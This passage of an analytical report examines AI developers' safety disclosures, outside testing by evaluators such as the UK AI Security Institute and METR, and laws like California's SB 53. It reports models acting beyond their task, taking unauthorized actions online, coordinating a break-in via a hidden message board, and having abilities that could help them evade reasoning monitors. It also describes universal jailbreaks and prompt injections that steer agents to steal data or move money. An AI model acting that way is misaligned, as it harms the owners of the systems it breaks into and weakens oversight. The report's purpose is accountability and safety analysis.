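Real software makes mistakes when choosing among attempts, so the gain would be smaller. Still, tests of the Thinking model cover Pro only if the testers gave it a similar number of attempts. OpenAI accepted this point for GPT-5 and tested the Pro version on biology, because extra computing could raise the scores and the Thinking version was already near the High threshold. Mahajan and the co-author could not find out whether OpenAI had done the same for later versions.

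They considered a catastrophe from GPT-5.4 Pro highly unlikely, largely because of OpenAI's classifiers. A determined user could also imitate Pro by asking the Thinking model the same question many times.

Neither the post nor the replies contain evidence that competition caused the gap. OpenAI published GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on several tests of general ability at launch, which could mean that it gave priority to results that help sell the product. But if OpenAI regards Pro as the same model, that would explain the missing safety results just as well.

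### Google's late card and its later reports

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. At the Seoul summit the year before, it had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and be open about its risk assessments. A spokesperson said on April 2 that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", according to Fortune (2025). Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on April 16 and said that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available.

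Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called the card meager. According to the same article, OpenAI said it published no safety report on GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model".

Google's reason depended on calling its model a preview, and OpenAI's depended on saying that GPT-4.1 was not at the frontier. The case for leaving out Pro depended on treating it as the same model as Thinking. Each time, the company chose the label that determined whether it owed the public a report. These labels are a poor guide to the danger, since a preview can do as much harm as a finished product if the same people can use it.

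Google later published more about Gemini 2.5 Pro. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared developers' published tests for dangerous capabilities. Its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes Google's biology and chemistry tests as having a "moderate level of detail". In November 2025, the month it launched Gemini 3 Pro, Google published a separate report under its safety framework, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. In it, Google concedes that its estimates of the harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse are highly uncertain because there is little historical data.

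Google first released Gemini 4 Argon only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, on September 30, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). It published a post about the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on October 13. Its full report is also dated October.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. It covers misuse, manipulation, loss of control, outside testing, and the possibility that the model recognizes tests and deliberately does badly on them. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although it was automating some parts of the work. METR reached a very different conclusion about Anthropic a few weeks later, but the two companies may really be progressing at different rates.

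Mills described Argon as a possible catch-up after Google had gone a long time without a new top model. Google therefore had a clear reason to hurry, but there is no public evidence that it shortened any tests. The restricted first release and the long report suggest that it took more care than in early 2025.

Google soon had a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which it announced on October 28. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) advertised its "state-of-the-art cybersecurity". Google made the model generally available on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The tests of Argon can't settle how dangerous Carbon is, because Carbon is more capable. Google had announced Carbon 12 days before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2, so releasing it the day after that launch doesn't necessarily mean Google was racing Anthropic.

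### xAI's model cards

Elon Musk's xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and now also calls itself SpaceXAI. It has published safety information at very different times relative to its launches.

| Model | Launch | Safety information |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | None at launch; model card dated August 20 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8 or 9, 2026 | Model card dated July 14, revised July 20 |
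| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | Model card dated the same day, revised August 17 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 21, 2026 | Two paragraphs in the launch post |

A week after Grok 4 launched, Nolan (2025) reported that xAI claimed to have tested the model internally but had given no details. This claim doesn't explain why the company hadn't published the results. The delay mattered because xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) later named expert-level biology as the area of highest concern.

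Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to business customers, also ran its own tests. It reported on its product page, *Grok 4*, that the model was less aligned than others it had evaluated and offered in the same way, and scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests. This criticism is unusually credible because Microsoft had a commercial reason to praise the model.

The company gave safety more prominence in its next cards. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, is organized around malicious use and loss of control. The company's emphasis had changed by July. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives its "primary purpose" as detailing the model's capabilities, and its sections on dangerous abilities and safeguards begin on page 19.

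SpaceXAI also promises in that card never to "silently downgrade intelligence", apparently referring to the hidden safeguard Anthropic had put into Fable 5 a month earlier. SpaceXAI is using its safety document to compete, by presenting its lighter restrictions as a reason to choose its model.

With its safeguards off, Grok 4.5 scored 80.4 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. That is only slightly below Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public. The two models may still differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.1 percent on CyberGym but was far worse than Mythos 5 at producing working Firefox exploits. Grok 4.5's card gives no results from a similar exploit test, so readers can't tell from it whether the model is more like Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5.

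SpaceXAI had its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) ready at launch and included some unflattering results. It reported that standard jailbreaks succeeded 0.04 percent of the time, down from 0.73 percent for Grok 4.5, but that the new model complied with 3.9 percent of requests in StrongREJECT, another jailbreak test, up from 1.5 percent. The company says outside evaluators, whom it doesn't name, corroborated its results on hacking ability. Five days after the launch, it corrected its figures for hacking refusals, self-harm and honesty, so its first customers may have relied on wrong numbers.

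SpaceXAI differs most from Anthropic and OpenAI on automated AI research, which it lists among Grok's strengths rather than its dangers. In one exercise, an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying to make itself run faster. It worked through 297 possible changes and proposed seven, three of which the company now uses in its public chat service. SpaceXAI presents this as progress, writing that models able to help build their successors enable "further reinforcement of the model-training loop".

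Grok 4.7 has a new, larger base model, so the August results may not apply to it. SpaceXAI's launch post, *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), describes an "entirely new safeguard stack" and says that 3.3 percent of risky hacking requests got through on the company's own test. Grok 4.6 let 6.9 percent through, but on an earlier version of the test. SpaceXAI also reports a leading score of 62.4 percent on a biosafety benchmark from the company LatchBio, a result others could try to reproduce.

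There is some direct evidence of commercial pressure. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Musk advertised Grok 4.5 as a faster, cheaper "Opus-class model" and that it was the company's first release since going public. Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026), an apparently machine-written news article, dates the public launch to July 9, the day OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available. Concluding that SpaceXAI launched without a card to keep up with OpenAI would be speculation.

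Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, sued the company in June 2026, days before SpaceX listed its shares. According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (2026), he alleges that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns and did not make safety a priority in developing Grok. These are one party's claims, and they concern the period before the 2026 launches.

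### Models whose safeguards users can remove

A company that sells access to a model can filter requests, ban users and repair a weak safeguard after the launch. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so users can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing. If the developer later discovers a danger, it can't recall copies that users have already downloaded.

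Open-weight developers have fewer ways to argue that a release is safe. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes two general approaches: showing that a model lacks dangerous abilities, or showing that it is safe despite having them. When it was published, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were taking the second approach for biological weapons. That approach requires a developer to block misuse and keep the weights from extremists. A developer that releases the weights can't control who has them, so it has to show that the model lacks the dangerous abilities or argue that the release adds little to existing risk.

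The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. It had tried to limit the model's hacking ability by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. The Next Web reported that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, while the previous model had scored 33 percent. The score therefore rose by 48 points instead of 57.5, about a sixth less. Moonshot published the weights in early November.

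Leaving material out of training should be harder to undo than refusal training, because a user has to teach the model something new instead of training it to stop refusing. But attack techniques are widely published, and anyone with the weights can train the model on them. The remaining 81 percent also suggests that a model can learn much of the skill from ordinary programming.

With the published weights, outsiders can repeat the hacking test and check the lower score. They can't check the 90.5 percent score unless Moonshot releases the unfiltered version, so they have to rely on the company's figure for how much performance it gave up. Moonshot said it accepted a worse result on a test that some customers care about in order to prevent misuse. This is evidence that competition does not always push a developer to maximize every ability.

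DeepSeek and Alibaba, two other Chinese developers of open-weight models, had published no safety framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026. The year before, the institute had found no tests by DeepSeek of its R1 model for biological or chemical dangers. Alibaba discloses more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and both its model developers and its security team work on safety, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

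The institute attributes the two companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation and recommends that they stop relying on the government to set their safety strategy. Its reviewers called this reliance "complete passivity". Deference to regulators is the closest thing to a reason for the missing frameworks, but it comes from the institute, not the companies. Open weights can help a developer attract users from better-known rivals, but that doesn't explain the missing frameworks.

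Outsiders can test an open model without the developer's permission. Mahajan and a co-author proposed a team of one to three people to run a standard set of safety tests on every major model released without a substantial system card. They thought this would be especially useful for Chinese open models. Cost was the main obstacle, as their own accidental $6,000 bill suggests.

### The AI Safety Index

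The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, compares the safety practices of nine developers. The seven reviewers who graded them included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing. The evidence ran through June 3 and consisted mainly of company documents, benchmark results and news reports. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey.

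The reviewers graded six areas covering 37 indicators in total. They could choose how much weight to give each indicator, and not every reviewer graded every area. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six results to get an overall score on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing | Answered survey |
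|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

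The reviewers also noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier pledges to pause, as Anthropic had, and that some of the four had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. This is direct evidence that competitive pressure affects the policies themselves. It is also consistent with GovAI's fear that other companies would follow Anthropic's example, though it doesn't show that they did.

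xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, but not mainly because of its late model cards. It received better grades than Alibaba for risk assessment and for its safety framework. It ranked lower because it failed on current harms, an area that includes safety benchmarks, privacy and publicly reported incidents. The reviewers also found no procedure at xAI for turning a crossed threshold into a decision about release. The company published a new version of its framework on June 30, xAI (2026), too late for the index. The grades also don't cover Grok 4.5 or its successors.

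Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index's method penalizes open models, whose business users can add the safety controls they need. It also warned against letting a handful of companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*).

The objection has some merit, because one indicator measures whether a developer stops users from removing safeguards by retraining the model, and this is very hard to prevent once the weights are public. But Alibaba and Z.ai also publish weights, and they received a C- in the area that contains this indicator, while Mistral received an F. The reviewers also criticized Mistral for weak results on safety benchmarks and for playing down the dangers of frontier AI. Mistral's argument about concentrated power is a reason to release weights, but it doesn't justify publishing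 so little about risk. A company that releases weights can still test for dangerous abilities, publish a framework and answer a survey.

Axios raised the separate concern that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its worries. This could make the grades harsh overall and might also favor companies that talk about catastrophe the way the reviewers do.

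The reviewers mostly see what companies choose to publish. The institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't verify what companies tell it. A developer that tests carefully but publishes nothing could get the same grade as one that never tests, and a lower grade than one that describes weak safeguards in detail.

Removing the information sharing area wouldn't solve this. Averaging the other five letter grades changes the ranking only by moving Alibaba ahead of Z.ai. Most of the remaining areas also depend on disclosure, since reviewers can't give credit for a danger test they don't know about.

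The current harms grade depends less on company documents, because outsiders can run the safety benchmarks themselves. On this grade, Alibaba and Z.ai score just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and well above Meta. Their much lower overall grades may therefore partly reflect how little they publish, though they may also have done less safety work.

The index can give companies a reason not to disclose accidents. Its evidence on accidents comes from publicly reported incidents, so a developer that discloses one may lower its own grade. Anthropic and OpenAI, which ranked first and second, both acknowledged that summer that their models had broken into real computer systems. If the same thing happened at a company that publishes little, the reviewers might never learn of it.

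## Outside tests of safeguards: what government institutes and independent evaluators could confirm

Government institutes and private evaluators also run their own tests on models, sometimes before launch or from inside the developer's offices. How much they can confirm depends on the kind of claim and on what the developer lets them see.

### Four kinds of claim

To check what a model can do, a tester needs a version that doesn't refuse. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, well below the 80 percent that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. But the model refused so many questions that its score would have been 90 percent if OpenAI had counted every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI published both figures. An outsider with only the public version could not have told whether the model's knowledge was above or below the warning level.

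To check how well the filters resist misuse, a tester needs the version customers get, with the filters on, and permission to attack it. Without permission, the tester may soon no longer be testing that version, because OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky.

Claims about how a company uses and monitors its models internally are harder to check, because an evaluator would need to read the company's code and logs and question its staff. Checking whether the company followed its own procedure requires records of who approved what and when, but not access to the model.

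| Claim about | Example | Who has checked it |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity | The UK AI Security Institute, in November 2026 |
| How well the filters resist misuse | OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks | Four private companies attacked the complete safeguards, but the figure comes from OpenAI's own test |
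| How the company uses and watches the model | OpenAI wrote in September that it monitors all internal work in which Astra uses tools | METR and the research group Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the monitoring |
| Whether the company followed its procedure | Anthropic promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees | Anthropic leaves this to a yearly review that it commissions |

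Anthropic made the promise about 200 employees in July 2026, so the yearly review may not cover it until 2027.

### The UK institute's hacking test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems. It tests hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete, and its builders deliberately left a weak route through the network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the range. In a test AISI reported in April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

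They left no such route in Zero Energy, a harder range whose first results AISI published on December 1. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps took five months to design, build and secure the range. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defense agency, reviewed the design.

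| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The table leaves out a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, which an unrelated technical fault cut short. Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence of a high success rate, though not of a perfect one. A model with a 78 percent success rate would still succeed in all twelve runs about 5 percent of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The five hours in Constantin's headline refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50.

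AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that its results don't reflect performance in public use, because the models ran with their cybersecurity safeguards off. A criminal with an ordinary account could not expect to carry out the same attack for $168.

Other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The network had automated defenses but no security team watching it. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to navigate but also fewer ways in. A setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

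AISI kept internet access off throughout, a sensible precaution because Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests that summer.

### What the test adds to the Critical rating

AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. A model can qualify for that rating through a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. Zero Energy tests this more directly than The Last Ones did, because the models had to find a way in that nobody had planted. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

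The setup error weakens the evidence that the models can carry out a complete attack, because such an attack includes getting in from outside, and some of that work was done for them. It is also debatable whether an unmonitored network counts as well protected. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because more time or better tools could reveal further abilities.

GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. At the three levels below, it solved 63 percent of the challenges labeled easy, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 percent at each of these three levels. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty.

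Outside tests are most valuable when they catch a rating that is too low, and here OpenAI had already chosen the highest rating. The AISI result makes it much harder to dismiss that rating as marketing. But OpenAI also relies on the model's safeguards to justify selling it, and a test with the safeguards off can't support that part of its case.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before its release. OpenAI published the system card on November 17, and AISI published its results two weeks later, so customers could use the model before they could read the institute's findings. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told the Guardian it had launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk security work than the tested version had, and with extra vetting for people who want broader access. That doesn't show that AISI's test led to the changes.

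### Tests of the filters

AISI found a serious weakness in the filters on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when it tested the model in the spring. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious hacking request they tried. According to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, a configuration problem then kept AISI from verifying OpenAI's fix, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of it.

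Later models did better, though the tests differ too much to rank the models. AISI's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June worked only for single requests, and the four private companies that attacked GPT-6 Astra found no jailbreaks that OpenAI considered serious.

A failed attack is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the attackers tried. Suppose a team of experts has the same chance of finding a universal jailbreak in every hour of work and needs 40 hours on average. The chance that it finds nothing in a test of *t* hours is

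e^(−t/40).

The team would still have a 61 percent chance of missing the weakness after 20 hours, but less than a 1 percent chance after 200. By this standard, the 20 hours that 10a Labs spent trying to get ransomware from Anthropic's filtered models are weak evidence of what a patient attacker could do. Real attackers also learn from each other, so their chances of success may improve over time.

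Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, tested Astra for a different weakness, indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that an AI agent follows them instead of its user's. Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks with goals such as making the agent steal data or move money. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one succeeded was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

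That is a large improvement, but the attacks came from competitions held no later than April 2026, months before Astra's launch. Attackers who could study Astra might do better. The result also comes from OpenAI's system card, and OpenAI chose what to include in it.

Developers will probably need such filters on each new generation of models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees hacking ability as partly a by-product of general progress in programming and working autonomously. If so, a company can't keep its model from gaining this ability just by not training it to hack.

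### Inside the developers' offices

The public can't test a developer's internal monitoring. In early 2026, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security, with substantial access to internal systems. METR (2026) reported several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had since fixed. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Readers could therefore use the exercise to judge that report.

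Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported several new weaknesses after a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI responded that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated that claim. The exercise covered the monitoring as it stood on July 21. OpenAI's September claim about monitoring all of Astra's tool use describes a later system, so the exercise does not confirm or refute it.

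METR also investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face from inside OpenAI. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days there studying how the models had used an unauthorized message board to coordinate a hack over several days. They had planned to stay for two days, but the data proved too limited and OpenAI invited them back twice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states at the start that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR could not write the same about its later study of Anthropic, which was heavily redacted.

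AISI examined whether people could still monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. Without writing out any steps, Astra had a 50 percent success rate on mathematics problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about what its written reasoning should contain in 93 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for Sol.

AISI concluded from these results that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. AISI did not claim that the model evades monitors, because it ran out of time to test Astra on long tasks. The testers also depended on what OpenAI's interface gave them, and in long hacking simulations, up to 80 percent of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing.

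Outside evidence on Astra's behavior is also mixed. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that AISI found the model would still pursue actions outside the scope of its task.

### When Anthropic must accept an outside review

Anthropic has written rules for letting outsiders criticize its risk reports. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment, because there are no well-established organizations or procedures for it. A review is compulsory when a report meets both of these conditions:

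- It covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research.
- Its public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets the condition about missing information. The condition about the threshold is weaker because it applies only if Anthropic itself finds that a model has crossed the threshold. The company judged in November that Fable 5.2 had not, so this condition did not trigger an automatic review. An outside review would be most useful when Anthropic's finding is in doubt, but doubt alone does not meet the condition. The Trust can still request a review in any other case, though that review may stay private.

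Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. They need experience in testing models for dangerous abilities and must understand how such tests can mislead. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies, which still allows teams that depend on them heavily.

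The reviewers see much more than the public does. Anthropic can cut trade secrets and dangerous details from the public version, but it may remove material from the reviewers' copy only when the law requires it or when it must do so to protect its legal rights. It can also divide a report among several reviewers, as long as each section goes to at least one reviewer. No single reviewer then has to judge whether the whole argument is sound.

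The reviewers then write a public report on the quality of the reasoning, their disagreements with Anthropic and whether the redactions hide anything relevant to those disagreements. They may not reveal confidential information, such as a model's size, cost or design, but otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. A reviewer who can't reveal a piece of evidence can therefore still warn readers that the public version is misleading without it.

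Reviewers' criticism may come too late to affect a decision. They receive a report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, after the executives have approved it. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so the public could wait more than five weeks after approval to read an objection. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later.

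The yearly check of procedure could cover, for example, whether the Trust had approved a reviewer. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the result, so it might keep even a favorable one private.

### What the published reviews disputed

In its reviews of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports, METR accepted the overall ratings for automated research but disputed the reasoning behind them. It disputed the use of a small staff survey in the May review and the finding on the research threshold in the November review.

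Evaluators with private information reached similar ratings, which is reassuring. But it becomes dangerous for the company to keep using a weak argument as its models improve, because a survey that happened to give the right answer about Opus 4.6 might give the wrong one about a much stronger model.

METR's November review covered only the section on automated research, so it did not assess the eight claims about misalignment. It also came late. The August report described Anthropic's models as of July 15, and the company's rules required it to publish within 30 days of that date. The review appeared about twelve weeks after that deadline, and Anthropic had launched Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in the meantime.

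### Short visits and changing models

Even a careful test applies only to the version tested. AISI later tried a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, and it finished the range in six of ten attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck. Two equally good versions with nine successes between them would show a gap at least this large about 37 percent of the time. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that no earlier model had done so, which makes a real improvement more likely.

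A developer can also change the filters without changing the model. It may block a jailbreak the day after a tester reports it, or loosen a filter because customers complain. An old test of the filters is then weak evidence of what users face, though an old test of the model's underlying abilities still shows the minimum it can do. Testers would have to return after each important change, but a developer that invited them once doesn't have to invite them again.

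Developers of closed models control access to the most important versions. AISI could run Zero Energy on an unreleased model with its safeguards off only because OpenAI provided one. AISI has more freedom with open-weight models. It tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and planned to test Kimi K3 once Moonshot had published the weights. But these tests take place after the weights are public, when it is too late to withhold the model.

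Relying on companies' goodwill can also put those that cooperate at a disadvantage. AISI's first published results from Zero Energy covered only OpenAI's models, and headlines focused on how easily those models had broken in. Any rival with an equally dangerous model avoided that publicity. AISI expects to test other companies' models in future, which would make the comparison fairer.

### Auditors with guaranteed access

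Anthropic recommends that third parties govern all the relevant frontier developers, deciding which of them must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. Where countries do this through regulation, it wants them to harmonize their standards so that developers don't gravitate to the weakest. In the shorter run, it suggests a weaker step, in which auditors or standards organizations could review the arguments under voluntary arrangements.

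Under this proposal, a third party would decide whether a developer's argument is adequate, and could delay the launch if it had the power to enforce its decision. Under Anthropic's current rules, the company can launch even if a reviewer publishes a damning report. OpenAI's November proposal for shared checks before developers cross agreed thresholds would also need someone to decide who has passed.

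To overcome the limits that testers met in 2026, auditors would need the right to test a model without its safeguards before release, to attack the finished filters long enough that a failure to break them would be informative, and to return to check the repairs. They would also need access to internal logs and the right to publish their conclusions without the developer's approval.

Developers can reasonably object that each additional person who can use an unfiltered model or read about its training might leak secrets, and that details explaining why a model is dangerous may also help someone copy it. Auditors could reduce these risks by working on the developer's premises, as METR did at OpenAI, and publishing their conclusions without the underlying secrets. Readers would still have to trust the auditors, who, unlike the developer, would not be selling the model.

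Regular outside studies of AI developers could be done with a small staff. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. One study of that size each year at all nine companies in the AI Safety Index would take about 250 weeks of work, or five or six people working full-time. Auditing every major launch and testing the filters as well would take many more people, and few have the necessary skills. Even so, the cost would be tiny compared with what these companies spend on computing power.

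Guaranteed access for auditors would also make being examined less of a competitive disadvantage, because every developer would have to wait for its auditors. Voluntary arrangements can't ensure this, since the developer with the most to hide can decline to take part.

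## California's SB 53 and the European code: when a published promise becomes a legal duty

For years, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. Since January 1, 2026, when the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect, California has been able to fine the largest developers for breaking the safety rules they write for themselves. The European Union has gone further. Its code specifies much of what the rules must contain, and its regulator can order a model off the market.

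### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small company could therefore build a dangerous model and avoid most of these duties. The legislature acknowledged in the bill (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) that such models may need further legislation.

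A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer must also follow that framework. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

Under SB 53, a developer's framework has to address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a much higher threshold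 for severe harm, so a framework built only around that definition would omit harms that the law covers.

The law also limits one kind of marginal risk argument. A developer may disregard information its model provides if the public can already get much the same information from a library book or any other source that isn't a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose AI model). It may not disregard information merely because a rival's model already provides it.

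Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can contain these summaries, but it must come out no later than the model. The card for Grok 4.5, dated several days after the launch, would have been too late unless SpaceXAI had already published the summaries elsewhere. It is less clear whether OpenAI's Pro versions need their own summaries, because the law doesn't specify whether running a model several times on each question makes it a substantially modified one.

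The developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. The public can't obtain any of these documents through a records request, though the office will publish anonymized totals each year from 2027.

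SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not silence or punish employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or their superiors about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

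These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but may not protect warnings about dangers that involve no lawbreaking.

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes. The total penalty could exceed $1 million, because the law doesn't specify whether a month without a required safeguard is one violation or thirty. The attorney general can also seek a penalty for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, unlike a shareholder suing over a prospectus, doesn't have to show that an investor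 lost money.

### The European code and New York's RAISE Act

The European Union's AI Act sets the legal duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers can comply by following the code of practice, published in July 2025, or by other methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

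The European code gives its signatories less freedom than SB 53 does. They must always examine four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must define measurable levels of risk in advance and decide which they would accept. With some exceptions, they must also have independent evaluators test the model.

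Under the code, a signatory may go ahead with development or release only if it finds the model's risks acceptable. A signatory that launched a model in Europe after finding its risks unacceptable would break the code. But the signatory makes this finding itself, so it could avoid the breach by calling the same risks acceptable.

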